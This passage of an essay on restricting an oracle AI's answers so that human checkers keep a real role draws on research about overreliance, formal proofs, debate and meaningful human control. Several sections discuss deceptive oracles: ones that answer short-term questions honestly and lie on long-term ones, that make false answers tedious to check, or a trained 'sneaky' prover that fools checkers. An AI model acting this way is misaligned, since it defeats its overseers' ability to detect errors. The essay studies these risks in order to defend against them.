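Suppose 60% of rashes caused by the gout drug begin in the second week, compared with 15% of other rashes. A second-week start is then four times as likely if the gout drug caused the rash, so its weight is the base-2 logarithm of 4, which is 2. Evidence against the drug has a negative weight.

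People who worked this way made more accurate decisions and accepted fewer wrong answers than people who got a recommendation, but they also rejected slightly more right answers. This is a good trade if wrong answers do serious harm. However, a pharmacist who adds up the weights for each drug will soon have a ranking, which amounts to a recommendation from the system.

Gajos and Mamykina (2022) found a further benefit in three experiments on food choices, reported in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* People who got both a recommendation and an explanation made better choices but learned nothing, even when they had chosen for themselves before seeing the advice. People who got only the explanation made better choices and also learned. They had to use the explanation to reach a decision, whereas the others could skip it. For a hospital that wants its staff to still be able to check an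 oracle in five years, the learning may matter more than the immediate gain in accuracy.

Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2019) also worried about lost skills when they proposed "programmed inefficiencies", deliberate obstacles in decision-support systems that keep people using their own judgment. Some are delays, but later designs also withhold the system's verdict. In *Never tell me the odds* (2024), Cabitza and colleagues had 16 orthopaedic doctors look for broken vertebrae in X-rays. The doctors first gave their own diagnosis. The system then showed them similar past cases with and without a fracture, and left them to compare.

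The doctors, especially the less experienced ones, found this helpful and became more confident in their final diagnoses, but their accuracy did not improve notably. The experiment had only 16 doctors, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement. Still, more confidence without more accuracy is a poor result for a design meant to make people careful.

None of these experiments tested a system that pursued a particular outcome. An oracle that did could still select cases or facts that favor that outcome, and the pharmacist may defend the conclusion more firmly because she reached it herself. Miller's design gives her some protection because she chooses the hypotheses and the system must present the case for and against each, but she can ask only about drugs she has thought of.

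### Hints and partial solutions

A hint gives the reader some of the steps toward an answer. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known test of hints, an experiment in mathematics lessons. Nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school practised problems and then took an exam without help. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4, some with a tutoring version that gave hints and withheld the full answer, and some with only their books and notes.

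| Help during practice | Practice score compared with books and notes | Exam score compared with books and notes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring version | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Students who used the ordinary chatbot did better in practice than students without AI, but worse in the exam, when they no longer had it. Many had just asked it for the answers. Students who used the tutoring version did far better in practice than those without AI, but only about as well in the exam.

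The tutoring version gave hints, but teachers had also given it the correct solution to each problem, along with common mistakes and advice on how to respond to them. The ordinary chatbot had none of this and was right only about half the time. So the experiment can't separate the effect of giving hints from the effect of having the correct answers.

This makes it hard to apply the result to an oracle. A teacher who writes a hint knows the answer, whereas the hospital asks the oracle because nobody on the staff does. If the oracle is mistaken, its hint will mislead the pharmacist, and she'll have less information to help her find out why.

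More direct evidence comes from de Jong and colleagues (2025), who studied partial solutions in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, people who saw part of the AI's solution relied on its wrong answers less than people who saw no explanation, but people who saw the complete solution relied on them least.

If people find errors by reading through an oracle's steps, leaving some out makes checking harder, which counts against the idea that a gap prompts people to check. Suppose a solution has five steps and one is wrong. A pharmacist who sees two steps chosen at random has a 40% chance of seeing the wrong one. Otherwise, she must work out the missing steps herself and notice that her result differs from the oracle's. She may well do that for a short dose calculation, but she is more likely to give up on a long analysis.

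A hint can also point to the step that matters. If the oracle has recommended a dose based on a patient's weight, "start with the weight" leads the pharmacist back to the same dose, while "look at the kidney results" may lead her to the mistake. An honest oracle that knew to give the second hint would not have made the mistake, so useful hints about an oracle's errors must come from another source, such as a colleague, a checklist or a separate system.

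Questions may be a better kind of hint. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a study by Danry and colleagues (2023), *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, in which an AI system turned its assessments of arguments into questions for the reader. People then judged the arguments better than they did with ordinary explanations or no feedback. This method suits arguments because the reader already has everything she needs to answer the question, whereas a question about the rash may require a blood test to answer.

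### Judgment or guesswork

The hospital can measure whether an unfinished answer leaves the pharmacist a real judgment to make. Suppose the system's best guess is right 70% of the time, and its unranked lists contain the true answer 90% of the time. To beat the best guess, she has to choose correctly from more than 78% of the lists that contain the true answer (0.70 / 0.90). If she manages only 60%, the hospital gets 54% of its answers right, which is 16 fewer correct answers in every 100 than if the system had shown its ranking and she had followed it.

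People in the experiment by Cresswell and colleagues failed this test on the emotions task. The system's best guess was right 67% of the time and its lists contained the true emotion 92% of the time, so to match it people had to choose correctly from about 73% of the lists that contained the answer. They managed at most 64%, since their overall accuracy was 59%. The system alone also did better on the task with names. But people with lists beat it at recognising objects, even though they saw each picture only for a moment. Choosing from a list can therefore improve on the system's best guess in one task and not in another.

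The comparison assumes that the oracle's best guess is honest. If the hospital suspects that the oracle is manipulating it, the pharmacist's unaided accuracy is a safer benchmark, and leaving her a choice may be worth some lost accuracy.

By this test, vague wording is the weakest of the four forms, because the pharmacist spends her effort guessing what the oracle meant. Evidence without a verdict has the best experimental support as a way of leaving people a real judgment to make, at least when the system is honest and they understand the evidence. Hints work when the reader can finish the problem and recognise a correct result, which is common in a classroom but rare for questions that need an oracle. A list is useful to a pharmacist who can examine the patient and ask when the itching started. If she can't find out anything more, she has to choose between the drugs almost at random, because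 the system has withheld its estimate of which is more likely.

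## Asking only questions whose answers people can check

If the pharmacist can't find out which drug caused the rash, changing the form of the oracle's answer won't help her much. The fifth restriction therefore limits operators to questions whose answers they can check. This helps against manipulation as well as inattention.

"Thinking Inside the Box", a 2012 Oxford paper on oracle AI, advises operators to prefer answers that are checkable, reversible and understandable. By that standard, it is better to ask for a bulldozer design than for a plan for the world economy. Engineers can study the drawings, build one bulldozer, drive it around a quarry and scrap it if the brakes fail. Nobody understands the whole world economy, and a new plan would take years to show results, by which time it might be impossible to reverse. The bulldozer could still be dangerous, because a test in a quarry finds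 only the faults that show up there.

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Suppose someone wants two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. She can try dividing by 2, 3, 5 and so on through the primes until she reaches the 23rd, 83, which works. If an oracle gives her the answer "83 and 97", she can check it with one multiplication, regardless of the oracle's abilities or goals. For a well-chosen 600-digit number, a laptop can do the multiplication almost instantly, but no published method lets ordinary computers find the factors in a reasonable time.

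A small change to a question can make its answer hard to check. A hospital that asks for a rota with no more than three night shifts in a row can check the answer by reading it. If it asks for the best possible rota, it has to confirm that no other rota is better. It can often avoid this by asking for a rota that improves on the current one by a stated amount, and accepting that a better one may exist.

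### When checking is worth the effort

People don't always check answers, even when they can. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. In their experiments, people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. According to a summary by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, the five studies had 731 participants, and explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than solving the task alone. Explanations may have failed to reduce overreliance in so many earlier experiments because reading them was as much work as doing the task, so people skipped them.

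A simplified version of their account works as follows. Let p be the chance that the oracle is wrong, L the cost to the pharmacist of accepting a wrong answer, v the effort of checking and s the effort of working out the answer herself. If both methods always give her the right answer, she checks when

v < s and v < p × L.

Suppose p is 5% and a wrong answer would give her five hours of extra work. Then p × L is 15 minutes, so a 12-minute check is worth doing and a 20-minute one isn't. But the patient may bear most of the harm. If she loses only one hour, p × L falls to three minutes, and she skips the 12-minute check even though the hospital would want it done. The hospital can make the check shorter or give her a larger stake in the result. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that payment also affected overreliance.

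This account also predicts the effects of the other restrictions. A one-word answer has no steps to follow, so v is usually no lower than s and the first condition fails. A delay changes none of the four quantities, unless she has nothing else to do and thinking takes her less effort than usual. That fits the experiment in which people waited 20 seconds for a chatbot and behaved much as they did after a two-second wait. Vague wording raises v, because she has to work out what the answer means before she can check it. In the IBM experiment, at least, it didn't lead readers to open the source more often.

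Operators can set a limit on the checking time v and reject any answer that takes longer to check. This guards against an oracle that deliberately makes its false answers tedious to check, since it makes the oracle responsible for giving answers that people can check within the limit.

### Formal proofs

Mathematicians can make a proof very easy to check by writing it in a formal language such as Lean. A program then tests whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. The program's output doesn't depend on how elegant the argument is or who wrote it, so an oracle can't change it through flattery or persistence.

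Sarma and Hay wanted to make a mathematical oracle's answers more reliable by joining computer algebra programs to theorem provers, the software used for this kind of proof. They noted that writing a formal proof was often harder at the time than doing the most rigorous ordinary mathematics. AI has changed this. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. According to the company, as reported in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, an unreleased model developed the solution in about 88 hours, and formalising and verifying it took another 17.

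A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what she intended. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so if someone writes "natural numbers" and forgets to exclude zero, the statement is false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. An oracle could then supply a valid disproof of the formal statement that is irrelevant to Fermat's theorem.

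The same thing can happen outside pure mathematics, since engineers also use theorem provers to verify critical software. The hospital could ask for a dose calculator and a proof that it never recommends more than 10 milligrams. The proof might be correct, but if patients with weak kidneys can tolerate only 5 milligrams, the calculator could still poison them.

People can reduce this risk by writing the formal statement themselves before they ask the question. The oracle then can't choose a convenient version, although it could still exploit a mistake in theirs. In August 2026, OpenAI published a 249-page manuscript with solutions to ten older problems, and Quartz (2026) reported that all ten came with complete Lean proofs. To find out whether the results are true, a mathematician can run the checker and read the formal statements and the definitions they use. This should be far less work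 than refereeing the manuscript, though it may not give her a real part in the decision.

She may also want to understand why the results are true, and for that she needs the written argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that a valid Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the accompanying text is correct. Their simplest example is the claim that

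p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but the written proof factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where p(x) is 1. A user asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to turn this argument into Lean. It returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who heard only that Lean had accepted the "translation" would wrongly conclude that the original argument was sound.

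Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in the Navier–Stokes release. The paper bounds one function using four more derivatives of another function than the bound covers. The closest Lean proof uses five more, so it proves a weaker result. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the paper is wrong. Hansen believes the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. So the theorem is probably true, but no program has checked the argument mathematicians read in the paper.

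Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program could guarantee a faithful translation of every mathematical text, because resolving the ambiguities in ordinary language is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This is a worst-case result, and a patient expert can still compare one paper with its code. *Unit* (2026) describes a proof checker meant to make that comparison easier. Each concept in the text has one formal definition under the same name, and each lemma or step has its own formal counterpart, so a reader can compare them piece by piece. The written proof has to be longer than usual, and the reader still has to judge whether the text and the formal version match.

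### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from its unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model around 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation. If each family has one main result, about 156 had a formalisation and 216 did not.

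The average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If an expert needed a 40-hour week to referee each of the 216 unformalised results, which is probably optimistic for research mathematics, one person would need more than four years to referee them all. Unlike in the factoring problem, checking the answers would take the reader longer than producing them took the oracle.

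On October 7, a day after releasing them, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the error, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says that outside experts detected it.

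The way this error spread is a reason to check first the results that other work relies on most. If ten manuscripts rely on one lemma, an hour spent checking it protects all ten, but a random audit is no more likely to pick the manuscript containing that lemma than any other.

Independent checking has been patchy. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts close to his field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). He expects mathematicians to take time to accept the results. OpenAI had consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about the release, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that the group had not endorsed the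 findings.

Some of the papers are hard to read. Infobae reported that by late November, Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University had called some of the texts AI slop, and a colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee had been unable to understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, perhaps serious ones. He worries most about the results that have no Lean proof, which are the majority.

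Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, said that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. That would have applied this section's restriction quite strictly and, if Sutherland is right, held back many correct results. I think Townsend's order is still better. When a theorem has gone unproved for decades, a few more months for a formal proof is an acceptable delay, and mathematicians could have spent that time on papers they already knew were worth understanding.

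OpenAI was more cautious with a later result. In October 2026 it said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, has a rigorous mathematical foundation. The proof is 1,147 pages long. Five physicists are deciding what to do with it and want to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it. If the proof is wrong, this will keep other mathematicians from wasting time on it, but until it is released only the five physicists and OpenAI can look for mistakes.

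### Questioning a stronger system

A weak checker can sometimes verify a claim by questioning a stronger party that may be lying, without following the full argument. Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. The stronger party is the prover, and the checker is the verifier.

Suppose the hospital has two batches of pills that look identical to the pharmacist, and the oracle claims it can tell them apart from photographs. She secretly tosses a coin to choose a batch, photographs a pill from it, and asks the oracle which batch it came from. If the oracle can't see a difference, it has a 50% chance of guessing right each time, and about a one in a million chance of guessing right 20 times in a row. So after 20 straight correct answers, the pharmacist can be confident that there is a difference, though she still can't see it and doesn't know whether it matters to patients.

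Traditional interactive proofs can similarly verify long calculations, but someone must specify the whole calculation mathematically. That doesn't work if an answer depends on human judgment or a huge database. In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed an alternative called debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing claims and a person decides which is right. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate needs two equally capable systems, at least one of them truthful. A dishonest debater may also build an argument whose flaw is extremely hard to find.

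They therefore ask what a person can verify with a single prover. Earlier work had shown that no single-prover method can verify every calculation that draws on an outside source. For example, if the result changes whenever any one of a million human judgments changes, the verifier has to check all million.

Chen and colleagues construct proofs for two kinds of case. In the first, the calculation is robust, meaning its result stays the same if a small share ε of the outside answers changes. The number of answers the verifier needs to spot-check then grows roughly with 1/ε. Suppose a result rests on 10,000 human judgments and would stay the same if 1% of them were wrong. If more than 1% are wrong, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong judgment. The full method also has to make sure that the prover put the right questions to the outside source, and much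 of the paper deals with this.

In the second case, the outside source is a low-degree polynomial, and the verifier needs to consult it only once. This version works only against a cheating prover with limited computing power. One could convert any database into this form, but human judgment has no known structure of this kind.

Robustness is a demanding assumption. In a long legal contract, one of the paper's motivating examples, a single bad clause can ruin the whole document. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more robust through repetition, for instance by asking several people and taking the majority view. But if three people judge each of 10,000 clauses, changing two of the 30,000 answers can still turn an acceptable contract into an unacceptable one. ε must therefore be below 1 in 15,000, so the verifier would need to check something like 15,000 answers, more than the 10,000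 she would get by asking one person about every clause. The method suits questions where many small judgments add up to an overall result, such as whether most patients improved.

Developers can also train a system to write answers that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI used school mathematics problems to train a small model to judge whether a solution was correct, a "helpful" model to write correct solutions that the small model would accept, and a "sneaky" model to write wrong solutions that it would also accept. As training went on, people with limited time got better at judging the helpful model's solutions.

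They also got worse at spotting errors in the sneaky model's solutions, so the same procedure produces a system that is good at deceiving people. The researchers knew which model was which, but someone using an oracle wouldn't. The training also needs correct answers, which the researchers had for the school problems but nobody has for an open question. Two years later, the complaints about the 722 manuscripts suggest that producing correct mathematics is still easier than making it readable. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promises better exposition in future releases.

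### Answers that nobody can check in time

A ministry that asks an oracle whether a new tax will reduce poverty over ten years has no quick way to test the answer and no formal proof of it. The ministry can first check the oracle's accuracy on shorter-term forecasts, but an oracle with its own aims could answer those honestly and then lie about the tax.

Researchers can study this situation safely with chess. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020), by Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, proposes training two kinds of chess adviser, both far stronger than the player. One is trained to help the player win, and the other to make her lose by giving deceptively bad advice. The player doesn't know which kind is advising her.

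Suppose a chess player wins half her games alone, 90% if she follows an honest adviser and 10% if she follows a deceptive one. If she always follows the advice and a share q of advisers are deceptive, she wins 0.9 − 0.8q of her games, so she is better off ignoring the advice once more than half of the advisers are deceptive. Researchers could give some players only a recommended move and others a move with reasons, and see which group loses fewer games because of deceptive advice. Advice is easier to judge in chess than in policy, because every game soon ends in a result and everyone agrees on what counts as winning.

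An experiment with reading questions is close to this design. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) had judges answer questions about stories they couldn't read in full. Some judges consulted one expert, who had read the story and argued for the wrong answer half the time, and these judges were right in 74% of cases. Judges who heard two experts argue for opposite answers were right in 84%. Both groups did much better than chance, but the experts could quote passages from the story as evidence, and a forecast about the next ten years has no such text to quote.

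Evidence from commercial advice is less encouraging. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a shopping experiment in which an AI system promoted sponsored products. Fewer than one in four participants noticed the steering, and a "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce its effect. In another experiment, people who recognised that an assistant was steering them still often chose the product it promoted. A warning that the oracle may be biased could therefore have little effect on the ministry's decisions.

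Operators can try to replace a question whose answer nobody can check with smaller questions whose answers are checkable. To decide whether to switch blood thinners, the hospital can ask the oracle which of its patients have poor kidney function and which trials included patients like them, with page numbers. The pharmacist can check each answer against the patient records or the cited pages. She may still miss a trial that the oracle left out, and she has to weigh the risk of strokes against the risk of bleeds herself.

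## Whether the human checker has a real role or a nominal one

The pharmacist is clearly making a decision when she weighs the risk of stroke against the risk of bleeding, but it is harder to tell when she approves an oracle's answer, because careful and careless approvals leave the same record. Her role is nominal if she formally approves answers but her review almost never leads to a justified change in the outcome.

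The hospital can ask five questions about her role:

1. Does she have information that could show her the answer is wrong?
2. Does she have time to use it?
3. Does she have the skill to recognise a mistake?
4. Does she have the authority to overturn the answer, without suffering for it afterwards?
5. Are the answers she overturns wrong more often than the answers she accepts?

A three-page report can give the checker the information she needs, but a bare "yes" usually can't, however much time she has. She may also lack authority in practice even when the rules grant it. If approving an answer takes one click and rejecting it takes two pages of justification and a call to the head of cardiology, she will reject only the answers she is certain are wrong.

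The fifth question is whether the checkers stop more wrong answers than they would by rejecting answers at random. In the hypothetical year described at the start, the staff rejected 65 answers, of which five (8%) were wrong, compared with 5% of those they accepted. Rejecting 65 answers at random would have stopped about three wrong ones on average, so stopping five could easily be luck, and the staff's role was close to nominal.

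To answer this question, the hospital has to find out whether a sample of the answers she accepted, as well as the ones she overturned, were correct. It can also plant answers it knows are wrong, provided someone removes the ones she misses before they reach a patient. Planted errors help show what she lacks. If she finds an error in an hour but not in 12 minutes, she needs more time. If she notices it and approves the answer anyway, she probably lacks authority.

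### Conditions for control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, wrote mainly about weapons, but their account also fits an oracle. They argue that being "in the loop" does not give a person control. Someone who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but she has too little information and too few options to influence what happens. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

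Tracking means that the decisions people and the machine make together respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts. It depends on how those decisions would change if the circumstances were different. In one example, a program tells wolves from huskies by checking for snow in the background. It does well on pictures like the ones it was trained on, but it would call a husky in the snow a wolf.

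The hospital can test for tracking by changing a reason and seeing whether the decision changes. Suppose a patient who has survived a major bleed says she would rather risk a stroke than bleed again. If the hospital still follows the oracle's usual answer, the arrangement is not tracking her reasons, even if it picks the drug that most patients would want.

Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon. In the hospital, the oracle's developer might know that it ignores kidney function and expect the pharmacist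 to check, while the pharmacist accepts responsibility but believes the oracle has taken kidney function into account.

Neither condition requires this person to approve each answer. A committee could test the oracle on 1,000 old cases, learn its limits and set rules for when to follow it. That might satisfy both conditions even if the pharmacist only clicked "accept", so a hospital with a nominal checker may still control its decisions. For a superintelligent oracle, tracing would probably be the harder condition to meet, because there may be nobody who understands what the system can do.

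According to a later paper, *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), an individual overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is the ability to change the outcome, which the pharmacist's authority gives her. Epistemic access is a good enough understanding of the situation, which takes information and skill. Self-control includes the ability to stay focused on the task. A shortage of time undermines both her focus and her understanding.

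The pharmacist has fitting intentions if she wants to do the job properly, and the hospital's first four questions don't ask about this. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that designers may not be able to stop people with bad intentions from doing the job badly, but suggests that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely. A pharmacist whose objections never change anything will probably stop looking for mistakes.

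### How a good checker can lower accuracy

Even a pharmacist who passes all five tests can make the hospital's answers worse. Suppose the oracle is right 95% of the time on yes-or-no questions. She catches 40% of its errors, and every error she catches gets corrected. She also wrongly overturns 3% of its right answers. In percentage points, the effects are:

- gain from caught errors: 0.40 × 5 = 2.0
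- loss from overturned right answers: 0.03 × 95 = 2.85
- net effect: 2.0 − 2.85 = −0.85

The checker's changes lower accuracy from 95% to 94.15%. Her judgment has some value, since about 41% of the answers she overturns are wrong (2.0 out of 4.85), compared with about 3% of those she accepts. But the oracle gives 19 right answers for every wrong one, so she has far more chances to overturn a right answer than a wrong one.

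In general, let e be the share of answers that are wrong, c the share of errors she catches and w the share of right answers she wrongly overturns. She raises accuracy when

c × e > w × (1 − e).

On yes-or-no questions, the human checker's overrides improve accuracy exactly when more than half of the answers she overturns are wrong. Several changes would reverse whether her overrides help or harm accuracy.

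| Change | Gain | Loss | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 2.85 | −0.85 |
| She catches 60% of errors | 3.00 | 2.85 | +0.15 |
| She wrongly overturns only 2% of right answers | 2.00 | 1.90 | +0.10 |
| The oracle is right only 90% of the time | 4.00 | 2.70 | +1.30 |
| The oracle is right 99% of the time | 0.40 | 2.97 | −2.57 |
| A colleague reviews the answers she overturns | 1.80 | 0.95 | +0.85 |

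In the last row, the colleague upholds 90% of her justified decisions and reverses two thirds of her mistaken ones. This improvement takes little extra work, because the colleague sees only about 49 answers in every 1,000.

In the 99% row, where the oracle is almost always right, the pharmacist would lower accuracy if she wrongly overturned more than about 1% of its correct answers, even if she caught every error.

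This calculation treats all errors as equally serious. She does more good than harm if the errors she catches would do more than about 1.43 times (2.85 / 2.0) as much harm as the ones she introduces. That could well be true if she stops overdoses, while her own mistakes leave patients on a drug that has worked for them for years. It could also be true if the oracle is manipulative and its few lies are much more harmful than honest mistakes.

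### Evidence from people working with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expresses each difference in performance in standard deviations to combine experiments that used different measures. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better.

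The outcome depended strongly on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, the pharmacist is at a disadvantage in judging when to trust the oracle, since she is right 80% of the time and it is right 95% of the time. The gap would be wider with a superintelligent oracle.

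In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is the arrangement most proposals for restricting an oracle's answers assume. Only three of the experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. In those, the combination did slightly better than either alone, but the result wasn't statistically significant.

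Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also covered the AI alone, the combination did worse, by 0.35, than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combinations that divided the work did better, which suggests that the oracle could summarise the drug trials while the pharmacist handles questions about her patients' kidneys. But this finding is exploratory and could reflect other differences between the experiments.

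AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for this second analysis. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the analysis may contain mistakes they didn't catch. But its findings agree with those of their earlier analysis, and the two share almost no studies. Results in both varied widely between experiments, so the averages don't predict what would happen in any one hospital.

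Some evidence from outside the laboratory comes from *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021), which reviews research on whether officials correct the algorithms they use. Police in London believed a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges overrode algorithms more readily, but often to detain defendants whom the algorithm had recommended for release.

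Green considers these decisions by judges harmful, and research he cites also found that the judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Individual mistakes are hard to identify because nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. In a more encouraging case Green cites, child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. So authority to overturn an answer can help, but it can also let people add their own errors and prejudices.

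### When errors become rare

The table above assumes that the pharmacist catches the same 40% of errors however good the oracle is. Research on visual search suggests that she would catch a smaller share as errors became rarer. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools among other objects on a noisy background. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

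*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and American airport screeners are also more likely to miss rare targets, and that the effect is hard to eliminate. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of the forbidden items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

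This is a problem for a hospital worried about manipulation. If 5% of the oracle's answers are wrong, the pharmacist may stay alert to errors in general, but one particular kind of deliberate lie could be much rarer than anything in the game. However, reading a drug report is different from searching a picture, and she may catch a rare error because it contradicts something she knows.

The missed targets have at least two possible explanations. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that many of the misses disappear when people can correct their last response. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributed most of the misses to wandering attention.

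If people mostly miss errors by answering too fast, the hospital could give the pharmacist ten minutes to withdraw an approval before anyone acts on it. That would help less if the pharmacist had been thinking about something else. Forcing people to respond more slowly doesn't seem to help. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of trials in which targets were common and people were told whether they had been right.

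The hospital could imitate these bursts with planted errors, but in the experiments the bursts also led people to report more targets that weren't there. Suppose planted errors raised the share of real errors the pharmacist catches from 40% to 60%, and the share of right answers she overturns from 3% to 5%. The net effect would be 3.00 − 4.75 = −1.75 points, about twice as bad as before. Planted errors are still worthwhile if the real errors she catches are serious enough, or if a colleague reviews the answers she overturns.

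### Losing the skill to check

A checker who relies on an oracle for years may also lose the ability to work without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out suspicious spots. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, they compared procedures done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share of these procedures in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

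That is a relative drop of about a fifth, which is large for such a short period. But Budzyń and colleagues didn't randomly assign anyone to use AI, so a change in the mix of patients or a seasonal effect could also explain it. Venet Osmani, an expert in clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

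A later trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the procedures in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
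| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more growths while they had AI, but their apparent gain afterwards disappeared once the analysis accounted for which doctor did each procedure. Three of the seven doctors did 25 procedures or fewer in the last phase.

The two studies disagree less than they appear to. Budzyń and colleagues estimated that exposure to AI cut the odds of finding an adenoma by 31%, with a margin of error from 11% to 47%. The results for the experienced Norwegian doctors are compatible with anything from a 24% drop in the odds to a 12% rise, so a drop of 15% to 20% would fit both studies. The difference may also come from how much the doctors relied on the AI. It didn't measurably help the experienced Norwegians, so perhaps they never came to depend on it.

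Losing a skill isn't always a problem. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that calculators have made people slower at mental arithmetic, which matters little because calculators are highly reliable. They worry more about AI models that answer questions of every kind, because people could lose the general ability to judge whether an answer makes sense. The pharmacist would lose little by forgetting the standard dose of a rare drug, but she couldn't check the oracle if she forgot how to recognize an implausible dose.

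### Who takes the blame

A person whose role is nominal can still be blamed when the system fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared human operators to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When an automated system fails, the operator takes the blame for something she had little control over, which protects the system and its makers. Elish's cases include the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Green similarly argues that when governments require a person to oversee an algorithm, the agency and the vendor can shift blame onto junior staff.

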